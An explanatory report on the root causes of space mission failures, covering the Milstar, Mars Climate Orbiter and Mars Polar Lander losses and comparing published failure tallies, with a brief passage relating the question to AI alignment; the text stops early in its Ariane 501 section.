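# Root causes of space mission failures: process errors versus unforeseen phenomena

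## What is a root cause, and what separates a process error from an unforeseen phenomenon?

After a serious mission failure, the space agency responsible for the mission appoints an investigation board to establish what went wrong and recommend changes. The board may find a mistake that ordinary engineering discipline should have caught, or it may find that the rocket or spacecraft met something no engineer knew about, such as an effect of the space environment that nobody had measured. The distinction matters because better checking prevents mistakes but does much less against a danger that nobody knows to check for.

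### The Milstar loss of 1999

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IVB rocket with a Centaur upper stage launched Milstar-3, an American military communications satellite, from Cape Canaveral. The satellite was meant for geosynchronous orbit, about 22,300 miles up, but ended up in an orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles, where it was useless. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. Nancy Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* uses the investigation board's findings to trace the error through every group that had a chance to stop it.

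The error was one wrong constant in a digital filter. Centaur's navigation unit passed its measurements of roll (rotation about the long axis) through this filter, which was meant to keep the stage from reacting to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. The constant should have been −1.992476, but an engineer at Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, entered an exponent of zero instead of one, and the value on the flight tape became −0.1992476. With that constant, the filter reduced any roll rate to zero or close to it. The flight control software therefore could not detect that the stage was rolling, and sent it the wrong commands. The stage rocked back and forth, its own fuel began to slosh, and by the end of the first engine burn the motion had spread to the other two axes. Small thrusters steadied it for a while but used almost 85 percent of their propellant. The stage tumbled again during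 the second burn, and the thrusters ran out of propellant soon afterwards. Nothing had broken, and both pieces of software did what their specifications required with the numbers they had.

The satellite's manufacturer asked for the filter early in the design of the first Milstar but later found that the satellite didn't need it. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Lockheed Martin left it in for "consistency".

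The slip was an ordinary one. The engineer had to merge more than 700 constants from many sources into one database, and the electronic file with the filter values had disappeared from the folder where a colleague had put it a year earlier. So he started from a different file and typed in five values by hand. His supervisor did not check them, and the only person who did was the control engineer who had designed the constants. He compared a printout with the original memo, but the two documents showed the numbers in different formats, and he missed the error and signed. *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2019) attributes the missed error to "lack of understanding by staff". Leveson explains more precisely that the checker knew the filter as well as anybody but did not know that someone had retyped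 his values, or that no simulation would run them before launch. Quality assurance staff confirmed that the form had all the proper signatures. They had rated the constants a low risk because constants had caused no trouble on earlier flights.

None of the tests that followed used the value that would fly. Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory ran a file of the correct design values. Analex, the contractor for independent verification, split the work between two offices. Cleveland checked the design value, which was right, and Denver ran default values because its engineers believed that their simulation would not exercise the filter properly. After the loss, both the laboratory and Analex's Denver office found that a run with the real flight values would have exposed the mistake. The laboratory's builders had made such a run possible, but its current engineers did not know that because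 the knowledge had been lost as companies merged and people left.

Lockheed Martin had another chance to catch the error about a week before launch, when staff at the Cape saw roll readings much lower than they expected. On Friday, 23 April, a guidance engineer telephoned the control group in Denver, got no answer, left a voice message, and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The head of the control group and the designer of the filter later listened to the message and rang the supervisor, who was by then back at work. He could not find the email and said he would call back. When he did, the designer had left the room, and he and the head of the control group agreed, correctly, that the readings had changed because of the new flight tape. Nobody in Denver spoke to the engineer who had noticed the anomaly or asked to see her data. On the day of the launch, another engineer saw the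 low rates and ran a check on the gyroscopes, but the checking program also used default constants and found nothing wrong. A third saw the data as the service tower rolled back but had no reference to compare it with.

According to the training slides *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, nearly every NASA programme has reviews, inspections, tests and audits, and the programmes that avoid mishaps are those where these defences work. The Air Force's Titan programme also had most of these defences.

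### Proximate causes and root causes

The wrong constant is the proximate cause of the Milstar loss. NASA's procedural requirements, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, define a proximate cause as an event or condition that occurred or existed "immediately before the undesired outcome, directly resulted in its occurrence", and, if removed, would have prevented the outcome.

A root cause is an earlier condition that let the proximate cause arise. NASA's procedure, as worded in 2019, also requires it to be "an event or condition that is an organizational factor". A mishap typically has several root causes. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) described a new version of the procedure as close to release.

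The restriction is hard to apply. Williams and colleagues name four root causes for the Titan loss: someone entered a wrong constant, the people checking it missed the error, the tests were informal and ran on default values, and staff at the Cape did not follow up on an odd reading. The first does not fit NASA's definition well, since one engineer's typing error is not an organizational factor. The board, in the passage that Leveson quotes, blamed "a failed software development, testing, and quality assurance process" that did not catch a human error. On that reading, the typing error is part of the proximate cause, and the root causes are the conditions around it. There was no written procedure for building the file of constants, and the board could not find anyone responsible for the whole process. Leveson reports that the programme office had halved its support for monitoring software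 development and testing since 1994, on the grounds that the software was mature and had given no trouble.

Other bodies use the term more loosely. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, defines a root cause in its *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014) as the ultimate cause or causes whose elimination would have prevented the failure from recurring. This definition doesn't require the cause to be organizational, so a bad batch of seals could qualify. Under NASA's rule, the investigator would also have to ask why the buyers accepted the bad batch, so the root causes counted under that rule will be organizational almost by definition.

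Both senses appeared in the 2026 findings on Starliner, the Boeing capsule whose first crewed flight had propulsion trouble. The first root cause in the investigation was organizational. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA had managed Boeing at too great a distance to gain the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that NASA and Boeing were still working to determine the physical root cause of the propulsion problems.

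Under NASA's 2000 procedures, the investigation board determines the root causes so that corrective actions can follow. NASA's training material calls for one member with safety skills and another with human factors skills, plus a non-voting official who ensures that the investigation follows the rules. In Duphily's sequence, investigators preserve the scene, collect the data from before the failure and set up a timeline, and only then choose a formal method for tracing causes. He writes that investigations go wrong when investigators look for support for a favourite cause, close the case early because the schedule is tight, or avoid a cause that would force a painful redesign. The investigations that preceded the Starliner inquiry had similar problems. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in remarks quoted by Astronomy that they had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause"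 or had accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly.

Leveson goes further and argues that there is no firm basis for singling out any one link as the root cause. An investigator has to stop somewhere, and tends to stop at an event that is familiar, departs from a standard, has a known cure, or is politically acceptable to blame. One of her examples is a helicopter shot down by friendly fire over Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency on entering the no-fly zone. The American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule, so the failure looks like the pilots' mistake only to someone who doesn't know about the exemption. Leveson's argument is a good objection to treating "the root cause" as a fact to be found at the end of a chain. It is a weaker objection to asking who knew what, because one can ask that about every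 link without first deciding which is the root.

### Who knew the decisive fact?

A process error is a mistake in design, building, software, interfaces, testing, review or operation that people could have avoided with knowledge available before launch. An unforeseen phenomenon is a physical or system behaviour that contributed to a loss and that nobody in the field knew about or had predicted. An accepted hazard is a danger that people knew about before launch and either judged tolerable or left unsolved.

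The knowledge test distinguishes a process error from an unforeseen phenomenon by who knew, before the failure, the fact that would have saved the mission: the team, others in the industry, scientists, or nobody. The name and the four levels are not NASA's, and they are separate from the distinction between proximate and root causes. As a hypothetical example, a probe fails on its way to Jupiter because a fuel valve sticks shut.

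1. Known to the team. A technician's report records that this valve sticks below −20 °C. The report never reaches the people who plan the flight, and they let the valve cool to −40 °C. That is a process error.
2. Known to others in the industry. The team never tried the valve cold, but another manufacturer did, and described the sticking at a conference two years before the launch. This is still a process error, since the team could have found out. If the other firm had kept the result secret, the verdict would be much shakier.
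3. Known to science. No spacecraft builder has ever met the problem, but a chemistry journal once reported that the propellant slowly forms a gum on the material of the valve's seal.
4. Known to nobody. Years of radiation alter the seal in a way that no laboratory had observed and no theory predicted. That is an unforeseen phenomenon.

If the cause of a loss had been described in a chemistry journal but nobody who builds spacecraft knew about it, the loss looks like both a process error and an unforeseen phenomenon. Which description fits better depends on how widely a competent team ought to read, and engineers can reasonably disagree about that. A classification that must put every loss in one category or the other will hide this disagreement.

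When a team knew about a hazard, we also need to ask whether the people who approved the launch knew and accepted it. Suppose the chief engineer did read the technician's report, found no room for a heater, and launched anyway. The team knew about the hazard, as it did when the report went astray, but this time the people who approved the launch also knew and took the risk deliberately. That may have been a bad decision, but it was not an oversight, and they would have learned nothing new from more checking.

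On this test the Milstar loss falls at the first level. Nobody at Lockheed Martin knew that the tape was wrong, but the team could have compared it with the correct value, which was in the designer's memo and again in the report that Analex's Cleveland office checked. Everyone also knows that people mistype numbers. Finding the error required no new physics or mathematics, only a comparison that one man made badly and nobody repeated.

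A single loss can have causes of more than one kind. In the earlier example, radiation ruins a seal in a way nobody predicted. If the team had also cancelled a long-duration radiation test that its own rules required, and had left out a backup valve to save weight, knowing the danger, the loss would have three causes. The unforeseen phenomenon damaged the seal, a process error kept the team from discovering the problem on the ground, and an accepted hazard made it fatal. Removing any one of the three might have saved the mission. An analyst who allows only one cause per loss must leave out two of them, and will get a different total from an analyst who counts every contributing cause. Even the Milstar case looks slightly mixed. Cutting the monitoring of the Titan software was a deliberate decision about where to spend money, and it would count as an accepted hazard if the managers had seen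 the danger, but by Leveson's account they mostly thought there was none.

### Why people ask this about AI

The same question comes up about artificial intelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. Some people expect that an alignment failure would resemble Milstar, where the decisive fact was available to the people involved but a check did not catch it. Others expect it to come from AI behaviour that nobody had known about or predicted. If the danger lies mainly in process errors, developers who test thoroughly and follow up odd readings have a fair chance of avoiding it. But they could do all of that and still fail if the danger lies mainly in unforeseen phenomena, because nobody would yet know the fact they needed. Spaceflight is a natural comparison because its investigators have recorded in unusual detail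 what people knew before each loss.

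## What do the tallies of space failures show?

The Milstar launch is one of many space failures that engineers at NASA, The Aerospace Corporation and universities have sorted by cause. Those who separate mistakes from unforeseen phenomena find more mistakes, but they disagree about the proportions, and two of them can put the same flight in opposite categories. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which flights they counted and how they defined their categories.

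### Mistakes and surprises

Paul Cheng and Patrick Smith of The Aerospace Corporation came closest to asking the question directly. *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007) lists US government space failures from 1990 to 2006 in 41 entries, 19 for satellites and 22 for launchers. Cheng and Smith describe the cause of each failure in a sentence or two and mark it as an "engineering mistake", a "technology surprise" or both. Four satellite entries and five launcher entries have both marks. They conclude that engineering mistakes caused most of the failures, and that poor workmanship, defective parts and the space environment seldom did.

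At least nine of the 41 failures (22 percent) involved a "technology surprise", so such surprises were not rare. But Cheng and Smith do not define the term, and it covers more than unforeseen phenomena. Four failures have both marks even though someone in the industry had already met the problem. WIRE, a small infrared telescope, lost its coolant because a chip misbehaved at start-up, a quirk NASA had already described in its application notes. On the first Athena rocket, vented hydraulic fluid caught fire and damaged a control cable, as had happened on an earlier European rocket. The Athena II failure of April 1999 came from a problem that had shown up on an earlier flight, and the failure of an Atlas rocket in 1992 repeated one from sixteen months before.

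The descriptions contain more of these warnings. Cheng and Smith report that in eleven of the 41 cases, somebody had met the problem or had evidence of it before launch. Two of the eleven look more like accepted hazards than mistakes or surprises. Engineers knew that the STEP-4 satellite would resonate with its launcher but left the problem unsolved. The Taurus programme had seen control valves jam several times and judged this acceptable because the valves had always stuck in harmless positions.

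Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, applied a stricter test of surprise in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, which covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software did something unexpected. Two NASA teams collected the incidents over two years. Of the 55, 39 involved spacecraft or launchers and eight involved aircraft. For each incident, she asked whether the project team could have known the decisive fact with reasonable effort, within the limits of the project. She answered no for nine of them, or 16 percent, and classed these as "unknown-unknowns", a category she calls "highly subjective".

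These nine incidents include five of the eight aircraft incidents and three of the eight launch vehicle incidents, but only one of the 31 spacecraft incidents. For spaceflight alone, the share is 4 of 39, or about 10 percent. Three of those four involved flight through air: a wrong estimate of the Gemini 3 capsule's lift, the sideways instability of a Pegasus XL rocket in 1994, and poor models of the airframe on the X-43A test flight of 2001. The fourth was an oscillation in the control system of a Delta III in 1998.

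In 22 of Prokop's 55 incidents (40 percent), the software had no code for the situation that arose. These 22 include all nine unknown-unknowns, but she judges that the teams could reasonably have anticipated the situation in the other 13 and did not. In one of these 13, F-22 fighters on their first deployment in 2007 lost navigation and communication when they crossed the international date line.

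Prokop counts only ten of the incidents as ordinary programming mistakes (18 percent, or 16 percent in her abstract), and none came from a compiler, an operating system or the choice of programming language. The error began in the code or its logic in 58 percent of the incidents and in stored data, such as the Milstar constant, in 16 percent. Unexpected sensor readings account for another 15 percent and wrong commands for 11 percent. In 85 percent of the incidents, the software kept running and gave wrong output, which is harder to detect than a crash.

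### Kinds of mistake

Other researchers sorted failures by the kind of work that went wrong, without considering whether the failure was a surprise. In *Spacecraft and Propulsion Technician Error*, Schultz (2012) reviewed 610 American launches from 1984 to 2011, excluding secret military launches, and found 31 failures. He compared at least two published accounts of each failure before assigning a cause. He attributed nine failures (29 percent) to workmanship error, eight (26 percent) to component failure, seven (23 percent) to design error, and four (13 percent) to process error, which he defined more narrowly than this report has so far. The other three had mixed causes.

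Schultz attributes 76 percent of the failures to human error in his abstract but 74 percent in his text. The lower figure matches his counts, since 23 of 31 failures is 74 percent and no whole number out of 31 comes to 76 percent. The 23 are all the failures that he did not class as component failures.

The 74 percent figure is a poor guide to how many failures people could have avoided, because it includes every design error, even where the engineers had met something they did not understand. Schultz lists the Pegasus XL failure of 1994 and the Delta III failure of 1998 as human errors, but Prokop lists both as unknown-unknowns. A component failure can also be the result of somebody's mistake. Schultz lists the 1999 rupture of another Delta III's combustion chamber as a component failure, though he notes that a change in manufacturing procedures had left pockets of air in the metal. Cheng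 and Smith add that an inspection had revealed a defective joint, which passed because the drawing was ambiguous. Schultz also lists the Taurus loss of 2001, which followed a history of jammed valves, as a component failure.

Schultz also tested whether each of the four kinds of cause correlates with launch outcome, and reports that all four do, with high statistical significance. This result was almost inevitable, because he assigned causes only to launches that had gone wrong.

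Schultz cites an earlier count by Tomei and Chang, which covered medium-sized American launchers from 1958 to 2010. They attributed 22.3 percent of 103 failures to workmanship, not far below Schultz's 29 percent.

*Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017), by a NASA team, covers 795 launches from 1980 to 2015 and uses a broader definition of failure. It counts as a failure any flight on which the launcher damaged a payload or failed to deliver every payload properly, even if the satellite later corrected the error itself. Of the 52 failures, it classes 48 percent as process, 35 percent as design, 11 percent as unknown and 6 percent as weather.

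These classes don't exactly match the split between process errors and unforeseen phenomena. Go and colleagues put each failure in only one class, and chose between process and design according to whether the investigators had mainly recommended changing a procedure or a design. Their process class covers manufacturing, assembly, quality assurance, repair and software. Their design class includes both ordinary design mistakes, which are process errors in the wider sense, and flight conditions that the designers did not properly understand, such as unexpected vibration or aerodynamics. So the 48 percent in the process class probably understates the share of avoidable mistakes, and the 35 percent in the design class mixes avoidable mistakes with real surprises. Go and colleagues say they don't know why the process class is larger. Procedures may be harder to manage than designs, or they may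 just be easier to change afterwards, so that investigators recommend changing them more often.

The smaller collections give less precise results. Newman (2001), in *Failure-space*, examined 50 failures of space systems and found that design, manufacturing, and the testing and verification of both came up repeatedly. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, who named four root causes for the Milstar loss, also worked from some fifty cases. At the U.S. Space Program Mission Assurance Improvement Workshop (2015), a team examined 49 cases from its member companies and 121 from The Aerospace Corporation's classified records of problems in orbit. It blamed inadequate design review for 60 percent of the errors it analysed. Because the team was studying errors that reviewers had already missed, a high figure was almost guaranteed, and it does not apply to space failures in general.

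*Spacecraft Failure Analysis from the Perspective of Design Decision-Making* (Kattakuri and Panchal, 2019) describes a 1988 scheme by Hecht and Fiorentino that sorted spacecraft failures into design, environment, parts, quality, operation, other known causes and unknown causes. The environment category would not separate unforeseen phenomena from process errors, because it would include both radiation effects that nobody had ever measured and radiation that the designers forgot to allow for.

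Kattakuri and Panchal analyse ten launch failures from 2009 to 2015, six of them of the Russian Proton rocket. The root causes they name are usually physical, and NASA would call them proximate causes. For example, they say the root cause of the July 2013 Proton crash was that critical sensors were upside down, and they list the poor instructions and the missing inspection separately as contributing factors. At least five of the ten failures involved a badly made or badly installed part. They mention no phenomenon new to the field in any of their ten descriptions.

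### The part that broke and the reason it broke

The widest tally sorts failures differently, by the subsystem at fault. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) covers 4,378 launches worldwide from 1957 to 1999, of which 390 failed, and classifies the 114 failures after 1979. Propulsion accounts for 64 of these, or 56 percent. Avionics (the onboard electronics and software) and separation (of stages or payloads) account for 11 each. Electrical, structural and other problems account for eight in total, and the subsystem is unknown for the other 20.

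Chang's "propulsion" category records which part broke, so its large share of launch failures doesn't show why they happened. A rocket engine can fail because of a bad weld or because of something nobody knew about combustion, and both failures are counted under propulsion. Chang writes that many failures come from human error, including poor workmanship and bad management decisions, but gives no percentages for these causes.

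A tally by subsystem may not even show where a failure began, because the trouble can become obvious in a different subsystem. Go and colleagues recorded both places for 52 failures. In 23 of them the trouble became obvious in an engine or motor, but only ten of those had begun there. Nine began in the tanks, feed lines and pressurization that supply the engine, three in the avionics and one in guidance and control. They give the example of an electronic fault that briefly cuts the power and shuts down the engine. They conclude that engines fail more often than their own reliability would suggest because they depend on so many other systems. Failures in solid-fuel stages mostly stayed in the subsystem where they had begun.

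Schultz recorded both the subsystem and the cause, so his list shows how little one predicts the other. Of his twelve propulsion failures, six were workmanship errors, two were component failures, one was a process error and three were mixtures. He files the Milstar launch under avionics, although the stage finally became uncontrollable when its thrusters ran out of propellant. A count by subsystem can help an engineer decide which parts of a rocket to test hardest, but it is almost no help in determining whether anybody knew the decisive fact.

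| Tally | What it covers | Cases | Sorted by | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Smith | US government satellites and launchers, 1990–2006 | 41 | Mistake, surprise or both | Mistakes caused most; 9 have both marks |
| Prokop | Software incidents, mostly aerospace, 1962–2023 | 55 | Type of software error | Unknown-unknowns 16%; missing code 40% |
| Schultz | 610 US launches, 1984–2011 | 31 | Main cause | Workmanship 29%, component 26%, design 23%, process 13%, mixed 10% |
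| Tomei and Chang, cited by Schultz | US medium launchers, 1958–2010 | 103 | Main cause | Workmanship 22.3% |
| Go and colleagues | 795 US launches, 1980–2015 | 52 | Type of remedy | Process 48%, design 35%, unknown 11%, weather 6% |
| Chang | Launches worldwide, 1980–1999 | 114 | Subsystem | Propulsion 56%, avionics 10%, separation 10%, unknown 18% |
| Newman | Space system failures | 50 | Activity that went wrong | Design, manufacturing and the testing of both recur |
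| Kattakuri and Panchal | Launch failures, 2009–2015 | 10 | Proximate and root cause | At least 5 involve a badly made or installed part |
| U.S. Space Program Mission Assurance Improvement Workshop | Design errors that passed review | 170 | Why review missed them | Inadequate design review 60% |

Averaging these percentages would be misleading because the same flights appear in several tallies and the compilers disagree about which flights failed. On 9 April 1999, three weeks before the Milstar launch, the upper stage on another Titan IV failed and left its satellite tumbling. Schultz counts this as a launcher failure, as do Cheng and Smith. Go and colleagues do not, because they treat that upper stage as part of the payload. They do count the space shuttle Columbia, which was damaged on the way up in 2003 but reached its planned orbit, but Schultz does not. Go and colleagues write that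 mission success statistics are "strongly dependent on the accounting approach used".

### Is bad workmanship rare or common?

The sharpest disagreement is over workmanship. Cheng and Smith say it seldom causes a failure, while Schultz says it is the most common cause. Twenty launches appear on both lists, so one can compare their accounts of the same flights.

Schultz classes seven of the twenty as workmanship errors. For five of those seven, Cheng and Smith describe a problem that arose before a technician touched the hardware or was outside the technician's control. A screw worked loose on an Atlas in 1993 because the rework instructions did not include retightening and checking it. On a Pegasus XL in 1995, somebody fitted a piece of foam incorrectly. Operators had raised concerns about its orientation, but others ignored them because no written requirement specified it. On a Titan III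 in 1990, the wiring and the software used different ports for releasing the satellite. The Atlas failures of 1991 and 1992 involved a defective valve, but the valve mattered only because of design changes that nobody had reanalysed. Cheng and Smith describe the other two cases, a Delta II with a damaged motor case and a Titan IV with damaged wire insulation, simply as damage.

The two lists mostly agree about what happened, but they stop at different points in the sequence of causes, as Leveson warned that investigators do. Schultz, who wanted to know whether space technicians need formal certification and says early on that he believed they did, looks at the person who did the work. Cheng and Smith were writing for designers and reviewers, and look at the instructions and analysis behind it.

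The populations also differ. Schultz counts only launchers, whereas almost half of Cheng and Smith's entries are satellites, few of which failed because of poor assembly. Schultz's seven workmanship errors are 29 percent of his count but would be 17 percent of all 41 entries, which is closer to "seldom".

According to Flight International, the US Department of Defense's report on three Titan IV and two Delta III failures in 1998 and 1999 attributed them to both flawed workmanship and flawed engineering, along with fragmented authority within the government. The Milstar launch was one of the three Titan IV failures.

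The disagreement hardly matters for the question of who knew the decisive fact. Failing to retighten a screw is a process error whether one blames the technician or the person who wrote the instructions.

### Launchers and satellites

Five of Cheng and Smith's 22 launchers have both marks, as do four of their 19 satellites, so by this measure surprises are about equally common in the two groups. The numbers are so small that one more such satellite would reverse the order. Prokop's software incidents show a bigger gap, with unknown-unknowns in three of eight launch vehicles and one of 31 spacecraft. These numbers are also small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. She used the category mainly for cases where engineers had studied the aerodynamics or physics without fully understanding them, and a launcher flies through the atmosphere at high speed, while most spacecraft operate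 outside it.

The mistakes behind launcher and satellite failures differ more clearly than the surprises do. In Cheng and Smith's cases, launchers often failed because of mistakes during assembly, repair or handling, such as tape wrapped too tightly, a cut made during a repair, or a motor case damaged before launch. Satellites more often failed because of an error in design or analysis. Engineers checked STEX's solar array in the wrong configuration and simulated the stability of a satellite called Lewis in the wrong orbit. Satellites also take instructions from the ground for years. Five of Prokop's 31 spacecraft incidents began with a wrong command or other operator input, and none of her launcher incidents did.

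Novelty may explain part of this. All seven design errors on Schultz's list occurred on new rockets: two versions of Pegasus, the first Athena, the only Conestoga, the Delta III and two early flights of the Falcon 1. Chang noticed the same pattern and compared the early failures of Delta III, Conestoga, Athena and Pegasus with those of American rockets in the late 1950s. Eight of Schultz's nine workmanship errors occurred on the old Titan, Atlas and Delta families. After a design has flown many times, most of its design errors have been exposed, but how well people build it still varies from one flight to the next. Many satellites are the first or only one of their kind, so no earlier flight could have exposed their design errors. This explanation fits the lists, though none of the compilers tested it.

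### Failures that nobody explained

The number of failures left unexplained depends largely on secrecy and paperwork. Of the 20 failures since 1980 for which Chang could not name a subsystem, 19 were Soviet or Russian, a third of that country's failures in the period. The Soviet Union kept its launch failures secret. Chang names a subsystem or another source of trouble for all 30 American failures in the same period.

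Go and colleagues class 11 percent of their 52 American failures, about six flights, as unknown. This category covers failures where either the investigation board could not identify the source or the researchers could not find the board's report. Almost no new unknowns appear after 2002, which they attribute to better investigation reports and easier access to them.

Of Cheng and Smith's 41 entries, only MSTI 2, a small satellite lost in 1994, is described simply as "cause unknown". They suggest that debris, a micrometeoroid or a build-up of electric charge may have disabled it, but they still give it one of their two marks.

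A list can also have no unexplained failures because it has no category for them. In February 2009, a Taurus XL rocket failed to shed its nose cone and lost NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory. Kattakuri and Panchal record that investigators could not determine a direct cause. Schultz, whose list has no such category, classifies the loss as a component failure and blames a faulty pressure initiator.

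An unexplained failure is also different from an unforeseen phenomenon. When investigators cannot find the cause, it may have been a loose screw or something new to science. Investigators can also sometimes establish a cause in detail and find that nobody could have known about it beforehand.

### How many surprises do the numbers allow?

None of these researchers counted failures from unforeseen phenomena separately, but their results put rough limits on the number. For American launchers, Go and colleagues' process class contains 48 percent of failures, which is roughly the minimum share due to avoidable mistakes. The true minimum could be slightly lower because the class includes software errors, and Prokop judges that a few software errors were unknowable. Failures from unforeseen phenomena must fall mostly in the design class, which contains 35 percent of failures and also includes ordinary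 design mistakes. Some of the unexplained failures may also have come from unforeseen phenomena.

At the lower end, Prokop's unknown-unknowns make up about 10 percent of her spaceflight incidents. Cheng and Smith's tally gives 15 percent, or six of 41 failures, after excluding WIRE and the two Athena rockets from their nine double-marked failures because someone had already encountered those problems. Any failure that was purely a surprise would add to the six. A likely candidate is a Landsat satellite lost in 1993, when a valve exploded through what Cheng and Smith call an "unpredictable mechanism". A share between a tenth and a third would fit all three tallies, though the upper end is little better than a guess.

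Nine of the failures were marked as involving both a surprise and a mistake. Better engineering might have saved some of those missions, even though nobody on the team foresaw the surprise.

The tallies cover only part of what goes wrong. None includes an incident after 2023, so they all miss Starliner's first flight with a crew. Except for Prokop's, which includes close calls, they also leave out most errors that did no lasting harm. The Aerospace Corporation keeps a much larger database, with more than 20,000 anomalies from factories, launch sites and flights. Its value became obvious after the Titan IV failure of 9 April 1999, when two parts of the upper stage could not separate because technicians had wrapped tape too tightly around a connector. Engineers checked data from earlier flights of that stage and found that the connector had jammed every time. A tally of failures would leave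 out seven of those flights, on which the parts separated only because they jerked the connector loose at the end of their travel.

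## How do simple mistakes pass reviews and tests?

Engineers expect people to mistype numbers and misread drawings, so they check designs with reviews and tests. When a simple mistake destroys a mission, several of those checks have usually failed too. Tom Gavin, a senior administrator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), drew this conclusion after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, he calls the loss "an end-to-end process problem" and says JPL's own checks should have caught the error.

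Investigation boards have found that many simple mistakes got through because the people checking compared a part or a program with a document that left out the decisive fact, and the two matched. In other cases, nobody made the comparison, or somebody saw a warning sign but nobody followed it up.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: the wrong unit

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and never regained contact. The navigators' last course correction was meant to bring it 226 km above the surface at its closest point. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) put the actual altitude at about 57 km, below the 80 km minimum that the spacecraft could survive.

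The orbiter used spinning flywheels to keep itself pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its single solar panel and tended to turn it, and the wheels absorbed the effect by changing speed. Small thrusters fired periodically to bring the wheels back within their working range, but each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. Lockheed Martin, which operated the spacecraft from Denver, gave the navigators at JPL a file listing the size of each push. The interface specification required the file to use newton-seconds, but the program that produced it used pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software read a push of 44.5 newton-seconds as only 10. It underestimated every push by the same factor.

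Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft once a day so that the effects of sunlight cancelled out. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

An end-to-end test of the ground software should have caught the wrong unit. Testers could have run the program on a known thruster firing and compared the output with the specification. The board found no sign that anybody had done so, and attributed this partly to poor training. The program's developers had not learned how important the specification was, and the team did not recognize that ground software could be critical to the mission. The corresponding software aboard the spacecraft used the correct units.

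The navigators had signs of trouble for five months. At first they could not use the file because of formatting errors, so they estimated the pushes from the contractor's emails about when the thrusters were firing. They switched to the corrected file in April 1999 and noticed within a week that it seemed to understate the pushes. They could not easily measure the discrepancy, because the Doppler shift of a spacecraft's radio signal shows only its motion towards or away from Earth, and these thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. As the orbiter approached Mars, the team calculated its path from Doppler data, from range data, and from both together. The calculations from Doppler data alone consistently put the path closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody found out why.

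JPL had a formal procedure for such puzzles, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, but the navigators relied on email instead, and some team members did not know what the procedure was for. The navigators also did not know until long after launch that the spacecraft calculated its own changes in velocity and sent the results to Earth. The board thought an early comparison with those figures might have exposed the error. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had attended none of the main design reviews, and expected the orbiter to resemble Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. The mission had one navigator besides the head of the navigation team, and their organization was running three missions at once.

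In the last week, the estimated closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival to 110 km. The team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had prepared one or agreed on what would justify it, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later. If they had consulted the engineers in April, they would have had five months to correct the course.

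The board named the failure to use metric units as the only root cause. It followed a draft procedure that defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that policy or an individual could have controlled. Under NASA's later definition, which requires an organizational factor, the wrong unit would be part of the proximate cause. The root causes would come from the board's list of eight "contributing causes", which includes inadequate communication, staffing and training.

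### Mars Polar Lander: the missing requirement

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was silent from then on. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. According to Leveson, the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, and the software should have ignored the signal, but the written software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not account for it. The software probably registered the unfolding as a landing. When it began using the sensor data 40 metres above the ground, it would have shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

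This explanation is probable but unproven. The project had decided not to transmit data during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) called that decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme. The board had "little doubt" about the cause but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists those the board considered plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. These were not necessarily equally likely, because the board called a failure plausible unless the design, tests or flight data counted against it.

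The obvious time to catch the omission was when engineers turned the requirements for the whole lander into requirements for its software. Somebody who knew about the false signal needed to ask whether the programmers knew too. Testing the finished software with the signal from an unfolding leg would probably also have caught the omission.

After losing the orbiter, JPL also asked more than 50 senior technical experts to work out what might go wrong with the landing. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and included a false touchdown signal among them. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts had no remaining concerns. They issued their final report two days before the landing. They had identified the probable cause of the loss but dismissed it because they relied on Lockheed Martin's description,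 and the software did not behave as described.

### Ariane 501: old code on a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about half a minute after lift-off on 4 June 1996, then swerved and broke up. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) contains the inquiry board's findings. The rocket had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

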